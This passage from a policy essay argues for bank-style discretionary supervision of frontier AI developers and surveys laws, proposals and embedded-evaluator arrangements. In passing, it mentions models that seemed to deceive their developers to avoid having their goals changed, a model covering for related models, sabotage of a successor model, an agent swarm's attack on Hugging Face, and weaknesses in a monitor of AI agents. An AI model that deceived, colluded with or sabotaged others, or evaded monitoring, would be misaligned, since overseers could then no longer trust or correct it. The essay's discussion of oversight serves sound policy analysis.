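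The Federal Reserve also told its examiners to put material financial risks ahead of "processes, procedures and documentation", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025). Bowman said this would make supervision more effective while upholding "transparency, accountability, and fairness" (Fortune, 2025). In an April 2026 version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) answered questions from staff and added guidance on new issues. Under the updated statement, supervisors should identify significant threats as early as possible and encourage or direct a proportionate response, according to Orrick's *Fed issues updated statement outlining supervisory principles* (2026).

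The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) that the April principles favour the banks on balance. The firm also notes that the Federal Reserve could apply them immediately, without the process that a new regulation requires. Leaders who worried about officials' informal power therefore restrained it by informal means, and their successors could reverse the principles just as easily.

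The Federal Reserve also plans to cut its supervision staff by 30 percent, according to an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Tarullo cites. Staff cuts leave supervisors less time inside banks to notice problems early, whatever principles they follow, though supporters of narrower supervision can argue that it needs fewer people.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Conti-Brown and Vanatta expect agencies to rely more on supervision now that courts will defer less to their regulations.

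### Who can replace the supervisors?

A firm that trusts its supervisor's informal promises also has to consider how long the agency's leaders will stay. Two Supreme Court cases from June 2026 concern how easily a President can replace them. Trump v. Slaughter arose when President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without the misconduct or neglect that the statute requires for removal. Trump v. Cook arose when he tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board over alleged mortgage fraud, which she denied. The law allows a President to remove a governor only "for cause".

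Nine months before the rulings, the law professor Kathryn Judge thought that six justices already believed that Congress generally can't protect executive officials from dismissal (*Bank Supervision and Article II*, 2025). But in a May 2025 order the Court had called the Federal Reserve "uniquely structured", which suggested that it might be an exception. The exception matters to firms because an agency can't credibly promise them anything that the President may want to undo if the President can dismiss its leaders at will.

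The earlier worked example, in which the supervisor loses 4 by keeping a promise and cooperation is worth 6 a year, gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose the supervisor's leaders are secure until the end of a presidential term, but the next administration may abandon the bargain. In the last year of the term, the supervisor will keep its promise only if the next administration has at least a 45 percent chance of honouring the bargain. If there is also a 10 percent chance from one year to the next that the President will install leaders who abandon the bargain, the required chance rises to about 55 percent.

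A promise that everyone expects to be broken in the last year is also hard to sustain earlier. The supervisor has less to gain from keeping its word in the third year if cooperation will collapse in the fourth, and Alder can work this out.

Protecting supervisors from dismissal doesn't by itself keep supervisory policy stable. Michael Barr stepped down as the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in early 2025 to avoid a dispute over whether the President could remove him. He remained a governor, but Michelle Bowman took over supervision and the policy changed within months. Staggered terms on a board help only if the board as a whole controls the policy and its members want continuity.

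### Legal certainty in Europe

Courts in the European Union treat legal certainty as a general principle of law, which requires rules to be clear and predictable enough for people to know their rights and duties, especially if breaking them has serious consequences. The principle doesn't forbid discretion. Degussa, a chemical company that the European Commission had fined for joining a cartel, argued that the law left the size of fines almost entirely to the Commission. The EU courts disagreed, because the law set a ceiling and criteria for fines, and a careful company with good lawyers could foresee the rough size of a fine.

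When EU judges review an expert decision, they mostly examine how officials reached it. The leading case was a customs dispute over an electron microscope that the Technical University of Munich had imported. In 1991 the Court of Justice held that an authority with discretion must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the person affected and give adequate reasons. The Commission lost partly because the experts it consulted lacked the scientific knowledge to judge the microscope. An AI agency with too few specialists could lose a case for the same reason.

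Judges have applied similar tests to the European Central Bank. Six French banks asked the ECB not to count certain savings deposits, which they had to pass on to a public institution, toward a limit on their borrowing. The ECB had discretion to refuse, and did. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the refusals, partly because the ECB hadn't examined closely enough how risky these deposits were. The ECB reconsidered and allowed one of the banks, Crédit Lyonnais, to exclude only part of the money. The General Court annulled that decision too, but in 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the lower court had wrongly substituted its own assessment for the ECB's.

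This approach suits work that an insider can observe but can't prove to outsiders. A judge can tell whether the supervisor read and answered Alder's explanation of a strange test result, even if the judge can't tell whether Alder investigated it well. But careful procedure doesn't guarantee a good judgment, and writing every decision for a future judge would slow supervisors down.

### Trading discretion for predictability

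Regulators can give firms more certainty without turning every judgment into a rule, most simply by publishing the principles that supervisors follow. According to Cooley, the OCC published its internal manual on MRAs for the first time when the new American rule came out. But published principles help only while they stay in force. The Federal Reserve has issued versions dated October 2025, April 2026 and, most recently, September 2026 (*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026), so banks have had three sets to learn in eleven months.

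Requiring examiners to give written reasons is harder to object to. OCC and FDIC examiners must now share the basis for a matter requiring attention with the bank, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). Written reasons let a firm correct factual mistakes and give a later reviewer something to check. They also make it harder for a new examiner to abandon a predecessor's promise without noticing. But examiners may raise only the concerns that are easy to write up.

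For internal appeals, Tarullo suggests letting a bank comment on a proposed rating before it becomes final, so that officials can change their minds without reversing a decision. The ECB has a panel of five outsiders who review its supervisory decisions if a bank asks. The ECB must consider the panel's opinions but doesn't have to follow them. Neither device would catch excessive leniency, since no bank would complain about it.

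Tarullo would have courts defer more to agencies that manage their supervisors well and review the others more closely. Good management would mean that an agency's leaders approve the main priorities, check that examiners treat similar banks alike, and stop examiners from using supervision for unrelated policies. This approach would give agencies a reason to control their own discretion, but judges might be tempted to impose the procedures they prefer.

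Safe harbours offer the most certainty but can easily defeat the purpose. If an AI regulator promised not to criticise any developer that completed twenty listed steps, Birch would complete those steps and stop. A safe harbour for candour would be more useful. Since the 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the penalty for many violations that companies discover on their own, report promptly and correct. Companies gain nothing by reporting trivial problems, because the policy only removes a penalty. An agency's new leaders would also find a public promise like this more embarrassing to break than a private understanding.

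The last option is to let supervisors act on judgment alone when the sanction is small, and to require more proof as it grows. This prevents supervisors from ruining a firm based only on their opinion but, like the limits meant to prevent capture, it also weakens the reward for safety work that cannot be measured.

Even modest powers may matter a lot to a firm. For example, a supervisor might be able to delay a release for two weeks on its own judgment but need a court's approval for a longer delay. If two weeks of sales were worth $15 million to Alder, as much as a good verdict in the earlier example, the threat of a short delay could provide the whole incentive. The law would need to stop the supervisor from renewing the delay every two weeks, because that would let it largely bypass the court.

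## Does any AI regulator have the powers and expertise to supervise this way?

At the end of 2026, no AI regulator can do what an American bank examiner does. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and test models, but it has few ways to treat a careful developer better than a careless one. Britain's AI Security Institute has a large technical staff but no legal powers over the companies whose models it tests. In June, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models, but the government had no supervisors inside the company to advise it on whether that was wise.

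### The case for supervising AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), Wills argues that a government should use supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. He thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions, so he wants governments to supervise its developers. The third condition depends on the supervisor's powers and staff.

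Under his proposal, the law would forbid companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports on a company's work and tests, and could then ask for more documents or sit in on meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

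Wills concedes to his critics that supervisors may defer to companies that know more and pay better, or use their discretion arbitrarily. He also accepts that their remit may expand until they lose sight of the worst risks, that companies won't always know how to comply, and that an overzealous supervisor could hold back useful products. He thinks careful design and hiring can keep these problems in check.

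He also worries about security, which is a bigger problem in AI than in banking. A spy who broke into a bank regulator might learn which banks were weak, while one who copied a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) would have stolen the model itself.

Some supporters add that each developer needs its own team of officials watching it all year. Checks before release come too late for some dangers, because a company may use a new model internally for months to help build the next one. In that time the model could sabotage its successor or be stolen. The officials could do most of their work remotely, since the evidence is on the company's computers. They would want to read the models' written reasoning and the records behind any claim that a model is safe. They could examine the weights at the developer's offices, to avoid creating a second copy that could be stolen.

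Dedicated teams are expensive, so they make sense only where accidents would be very harmful and there are few firms to watch. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American frontier developers at five to ten.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Bank supervisors can check their opinions against capital ratios and a long record of failures, and nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of core damage. AI regulators have no agreed equivalent. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, experts disagree about how to identify and measure the risks of frontier AI, when those risks will arise and how to respond to them.

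They suggest that reducing this uncertainty is arguably the main job of regulation for now. That is a good reason to let officials into the companies, but a weaker reason to let them decide how well to treat each company, because supervisors who are still learning what the risks are will often misjudge who is handling them well.

Bank supervisors partly avoid this problem by mostly judging how a bank manages its risks and leaving the measuring to the bank. An AI supervisor could likewise ask whether Birch has a sensible procedure for handling odd test results, without knowing what a particular result means, and could compare it with rivals' procedures. But if all the developers relied on the same flawed test, the supervisor would find nothing wrong by comparing them.

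The comparison with banks is more helpful for deciding whom the law should cover. Bank supervisors oversee a firm, whereas many AI laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below the threshold in a proposed California law, although it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming. They propose covering companies instead, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research. That suits discretionary supervision, because habits like Alder's belong to the company and outlast any one model.

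### What the law allows

The table shows what officials can do under the main laws and arrangements at the end of 2026.

| | What officials can see | Can they test models? | What they can do to a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and information they request to check compliance | Yes, with access to source code if they need it | Require safeguards, restrict or withdraw a model, or fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if higher) |
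| California's SB 53 | Published reports, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No | Sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever companies agree to share | By agreement | Nothing |
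| US executive order of June 2026 | Whatever companies agree to share before release | By agreement | Nothing under the order itself |

The EU comes closest to discretionary supervision. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of the most powerful models, through its AI Office. These duties leave much to judgment. Developers must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", test their models with methods that reflect the state of the art, and maintain an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail, but companies that sign it still have to decide whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable and explain the decision to the AI Office.

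An official could use those words to ask Birch why it closed its investigation of the odd hacking score so quickly. If Birch's documents didn't answer the question, the AI Office could test the model itself or bring in independent experts. It can require extra safeguards once such an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". But the Act doesn't provide for officials to work permanently inside a company, so the AI Office would have to learn about the investigation before it could ask.

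The AI Office also has little to offer Alder. The Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but a discount on fines doesn't help a company that has broken no rules. The Office gives no ratings, and developers don't need its approval for each release.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but the EU still depends on what they choose to tell it. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the Act counts as a reportable incident. A supervisor with regular access to the company could have asked about both incidents.

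California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, but no official has the job of deciding whether they are. The state's attorney general can sue a company that departs from its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. If Alder promises to investigate every odd result, it creates a legal duty for itself that Birch can avoid by promising less.

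The New York law requires similar disclosures but may develop differently, because it puts a new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write regulations and charge developers for its costs, and it will have colleagues who examine firms for a living. (The department's former head was the official accused in the Vullo case, so New York also has experience of how such discretion can go wrong.)

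### Power without supervision

The US government has shown that it can intervene forcefully without any AI statute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, told Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal reported that both companies considered the government's moves excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

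The power to do this already existed. In 2024, LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had listed export controls among the most promising existing powers over frontier AI, along with the Defense Production Act and consumer protection law. But LawAI thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation.

These interventions gave officials wide discretion without the routine access that is supposed to inform it. They also did little to reward careful work. Other developers couldn't tell what Anthropic might have done beforehand to be treated better, so they had no particular reason to read more transcripts.

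An executive order signed on 2 June takes a gentler approach. Developers can volunteer a model for government review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* quotes the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who welcomed the order for rejecting mandatory licences. The same post objects that the thresholds for review are classified, so researchers may not know whether the order covers the model they are training. Firms that don't know whether they are covered can't respond to any incentive the order creates.

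### Who would use judgment under the federal proposals?

Three leading developers published plans for federal regulation in June 2026. They differ a great deal in how much they would leave to officials.

Google's plan leaves the least room for discretionary supervision. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, 2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Until the FARO had developed technical standards, professional auditors would review a predefined set of documents once a year to check whether each developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the auditors' findings before they completed their report, which would stay confidential. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, calls the audits voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic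 approach to AI governance*.

Birch would do well under this plan, because its framework could promise very little and its odd hacking score might not appear in the standard documents. The predefined list protects trade secrets and makes audits consistent, but it excludes the open-ended inquiry that makes a supervisor more useful than an auditor.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give a larger role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, judge whether their safeguards worked and recommend changes, but it couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so CAISI's opinion would matter mainly through publicity. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

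Khan's (2026) commentary *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which shares its title with the plan it discusses, points out that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Suppose five developers each release six important models a year, and each evaluation takes one team four weeks. That is 120 team-weeks of work a year, which three teams could manage. But if all five developers released a model in the same week and the deadline for evaluation was four weeks, two of the models would go unevaluated. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could release its model when its rivals did.

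Khan also notes that OpenAI wants an "adaptive" institution, which in practice means a discretionary one. She argues that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from whichever company knows the most.

Anthropic (2026) proposes a tougher plan in its Advanced AI Framework, which says governments should have a way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Under this plan, an agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it had corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington at the time.

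The agency's role would depend heavily on which of Anthropic's optional safeguards Congress chose. Under "cabined discretion", as Anthropic calls it, the agency could act only on a list of specific violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. It would still have to judge whether the developer's outside evaluator was qualified and had enough time and access. But the crucial judgment about whether a model was too dangerous would come from the evaluator or from the developer's own risk assessment.

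Under another optional safeguard, no developer may be "advantaged or disadvantaged" for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation record or its dangerous capabilities. This would protect companies from political favouritism. Read strictly, it would also stop the agency from treating Alder better for its candour.

### A FINRA for AI

In July the idea of an industry-funded AI regulator gained support. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar AI standards body on 14 July, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to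 develop. The proposed regulator would report to the SEC, but it was unclear from Bloomberg's report what the regulator would assess or who would pay for it.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, fills in many of the details, and his version resembles bank supervision more than Google's does. Its examiners would review a developer's practices, from choosing training data to monitoring released models, and would also cover models used only within the company. If a developer disputed a finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. The body could impose light sanctions itself, such as extra tests or stricter monitoring, while a federal agency would normally handle suspensions and large fines.

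Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, as they do 12 to 10 at FINRA, and only the board could remove its members. Thomas argues that such a board could protect the regulator from politics better than a federal agency can, because the President can remove the heads of independent agencies at will after the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter. If this protection worked, it would help with the problem of promises that end when the leadership changes.

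The companies are a less reliable part of the design. Thomas expects each developer to want its rivals scrutinised, which would push the body to enforce its rules. But if Alder admitted a lapse, its rivals on the board might have a commercial reason to treat the admission harshly. Rivalry also wouldn't help where all the developers would prefer a lenient standard.

Anthropic's chief executive has since called for government to have stronger powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. According to the summary of the essay in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), government could block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive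 decisions. To pace development, a qualified agency would stop models that reached certain capability levels without matching safeguards.

Someone would have to decide whether the safeguards matched, so the plan would concentrate a lot of discretion in a few decisions. Each could be worth far more to a developer than the $15 million verdict in the earlier example. That would strengthen both Alder's reason to do good safety work and Birch's reason to influence the officials.

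None of this is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but Parekh notes that the bill would still need the President's signature.

### Hiring people who can tell good work from bad

Even bank regulators struggle to find enough people with the right skills. The combined assets of the five largest American bank groups grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, more than a threefold increase after inflation. According to Tarullo (2026), the number of examiners at the Comptroller's office rose by about 27 percent over the same period. The banks' business also became more complicated. Tarullo thinks it very unlikely that the average supervisor at a large bank can detect hidden risks that the rules fail to contain. After Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC found in its own review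 that it had struggled to staff the team supervising the bank and that the team lacked suitable experience.

AI regulators face a wider pay gap. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. The ordinary US federal pay scale has a maximum of just under $200,000, and Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at up to about £145,000.

The British institute had hired more than 100 technical staff by 2025 despite low pay, which supports Wills's argument that governments can attract people by offering them public service and real influence. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and were responsible for the whole AI Act. Headcount is also a poor guide to whether an agency can supervise, because someone who is excellent at testing models may not know how to tell whether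 a company's managers are ignoring their safety team.

If the industry paid, the cost would be manageable. Supervising five AI developers with teams as large as the New York Fed's in 2014, including specialists, would take about 110 people. At $1 million each, they would cost $110 million a year, compared with $22 million at $200,000 each. Anthropic's plan would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so even the larger sum would be about 2 percent of what five companies at that threshold spend.

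Politics is a bigger obstacle than cost. OpenAI wants CAISI to have the flexible hiring powers that Congress gave the federal office that runs semiconductor subsidies, and it wants experts to be able to serve temporary tours in government. But experts who come from a developer for a short tour and then return to it may be reluctant to criticise it. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn $1 million, which is one of his main arguments for a private body. Google likewise says a FARO could pay market rates.

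Perhaps not every supervisor needs to be a specialist worth $1 million. Tarullo quotes Michael Hsu, a former head of the Comptroller's office, whose list of what a bank supervisor needs begins with "curiosity, a nose for b.s., fluency with numbers". A generalist with those qualities could often tell that an explanation like Birch's for its odd test result was weak. But generalists would need specialists to look at what they find, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did.

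### What an informed outsider can judge

Some safety work is much easier to assess than the rest. The examples in the table run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

| Safety work | What a supervisor could check | What experts might still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping safeguards switched on | Whether the filters ran, and how soon anyone noticed when they didn't | Very little |
| Protecting a model from theft | Who has access, and whether hired testers managed to break in | How much protection is enough against a foreign intelligence service |
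| Following up odd results | Who read the transcripts, and whether their doubts reached the person who approved the release | When to stop investigating |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Whether the testers had enough time and tried hard to make the model succeed | How well the test predicts harm in the real world |
| Showing that a model won't deceive its developer | Whether the company reported the evidence fairly | What the evidence means |

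Most of the differences between Alder and Birch are in the first and third rows. This is encouraging, because a supervisor wouldn't need a theory of machine deception to see that one company had looked into a strange result and the other had filed it without investigating.

The last row includes some of the most important work, and experts disagree strongly about it. In some experiments, models seem to have deceived their developers to avoid having their goals changed. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that researchers dispute whether these results predict how models will behave outside the laboratory. Khan writes that there are no accepted ways to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself, two of the dangers at the centre of OpenAI's plan. Under that plan, CAISI would work with the companies it assesses to develop methods for measuring self-improvement.

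A supervisor could reasonably respond by judging only whether the company handled the evidence honestly and carefully. But this could shift effort toward the work that supervisors understand best. If supervisors can credit well-maintained filters but can't tell good research on deception from bad, developers will put more people on filters. The multitask problem would then reappear among the kinds of work that no metric captures.

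A supervisor with strong scientific opinions might make the opposite mistake and reward companies that share them. Because there are only a few developers to oversee, a supervisor who backed the wrong research method could push most of the industry towards it.

### Could AI tools make up for a lack of experts?

An AI company holds far more evidence than officials could read. Reading the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 13 years of full-time work. The AI warning system that Tarullo suggested for banks would therefore be even more useful at an AI developer, where much of the evidence is already text.

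S&P Global's *Closing the Gap* similarly argues that AI could sort and label huge data sets for financial regulators in real time, though many regulators still struggle with basic problems in the data they have.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 of 100,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and such a tool catches 90 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would produce about 1,018 warnings, of which 18 would be real. A person could read them all in about a month. The supervisor would not learn about the other two problems unless something else drew attention to them.

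The most capable tools come from the companies under supervision. If officials used Alder's model to search Alder's records, the company might be able to see their questions and learn what worried them. It could also change or withdraw the model. The model might overlook the same things as the closely related models whose transcripts it was reading, or even deliberately cover for them. If it did cover for them, it would be of little use for grading tests of deception.

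Using a rival's model would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the rival would have a commercial reason to want Alder in trouble. Officials could also run a model with freely downloadable weights on government computers. This would give them control of the tool and keep their questions private, but the model might be weaker.

Combining several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Two tools that each catch 90 percent of problems would together miss 1 percent if their errors were unrelated, but 10 percent if they missed the same problems. Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the actual figure is probably somewhere in between. Officials could find out by planting known problems in the records and counting how many each tool missed, although planted problems may be easier to spot than real ones.

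AI also helps the companies look diligent. Birch could have a model write a forty-page investigation of its odd test result in a few minutes, with hypotheses it had never tested. Convincing reports that are this easy to produce would lead supervisors to credit more companies with work they hadn't done, which would weaken Alder's incentive. Supervisors would have to rely less on reports and more on evidence that is harder to fake, such as computer logs of the tests or a conversation with the researcher who supposedly ran them.

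## What have evaluators embedded in AI companies shown so far?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's but without a regulator's legal powers. They work for a nonprofit and are the closest equivalent to bank examiners inside AI companies. The arrangements are voluntary and only weeks old. Together with the outside reviews that led up to them, they offer some evidence that a well-placed outsider can judge safety work that metrics miss, but much less evidence that companies do more of that work as a result.

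### Anthropic's terms

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called on 12 September for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. As a first step, Amodei wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry" and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for rivals. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* reports that the evaluators would be able to publish without the company's editorial control (Nolan, 2026).

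Evaluators had wanted something like this for a while. Until recently they often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's habits as much as on its model, such as how it responds when a model does something worrying. Alder and Birch differ in these habits, and testing their finished models would not reveal the difference.

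The details came in October, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Ukrainian account by Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the main terms:

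- METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.
- METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.
- Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models.
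- METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction covers.

The last term lets METR warn readers about evidence it can't show them. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors and the job assigned to each.

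| Assessor | What it examines | How the work is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run in the first phase |
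| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no publishing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

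Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule about conversations. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also removes much of the benefit of being inside. An engineer's remark that nobody read the transcripts is observable, and under this rule Apollo has to make it verifiable before the public can hear it. (Apollo can still use the remark to decide where to look.)

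Several safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI had delivered much less than Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it talks substantively with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

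Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI did this voluntarily and thinks it picked good evaluators, but he agrees that it fell short of the pledge. He is less sure about Goodfire, whose role he thinks looks like contract work. Apollo had argued in September that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has, but seven weeks later it accepted much less. That may have been sensible, since the alternative was probably no access, but it shows that the company sets the terms.

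The four pilots are too recent to have shown much. Transluce's six-week pilot began only in early December, and Apollo's four-month pilot will run into 2027.

### What the White House Accord requires

The leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, before Anthropic or OpenAI announced its terms for evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes a voluntary agreement with four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The White House was considering making the framework binding.

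The companies pledged to partner with independent "auditors or evaluators", in Anthropic's words. This wording lets a company choose an audit against a set standard over an evaluator with open-ended access. Birch could sign the Accord and fulfil this pledge by hiring an auditor to check that it had run its tests.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Because the auditors are due before the standards, they may at first have to rely on their own judgment or on whatever the company says its standards are.

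### What reviewers found inside

METR was reviewing Anthropic's work well before the October terms. In May 2026 it published a review of one section of the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that it had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

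METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Discretionary supervision depends on this kind of judgment. METR assessed the quality of Anthropic's work separately from whether its conclusion was right, which no metric did. A regulator that checked only the conclusion would have found nothing to criticize. The review also seems to have had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed.

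The November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, METR saw internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers, according to Brinsa. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access exceeded METR's expectations. The date each model became available to most employees was among the most useful facts. Outsiders see only public launches, so they can't tell how long employees have already been using a model to help build the next one.

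Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

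METR could also compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Using figures from the private version, it calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version gave the acceleration as below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

At OpenAI, METR has found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and the two organizations have provisionally agreed on a further assessment.

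### What the public can't check

The most revealing assessment also had the most important redactions. Anthropic withheld most of the key evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

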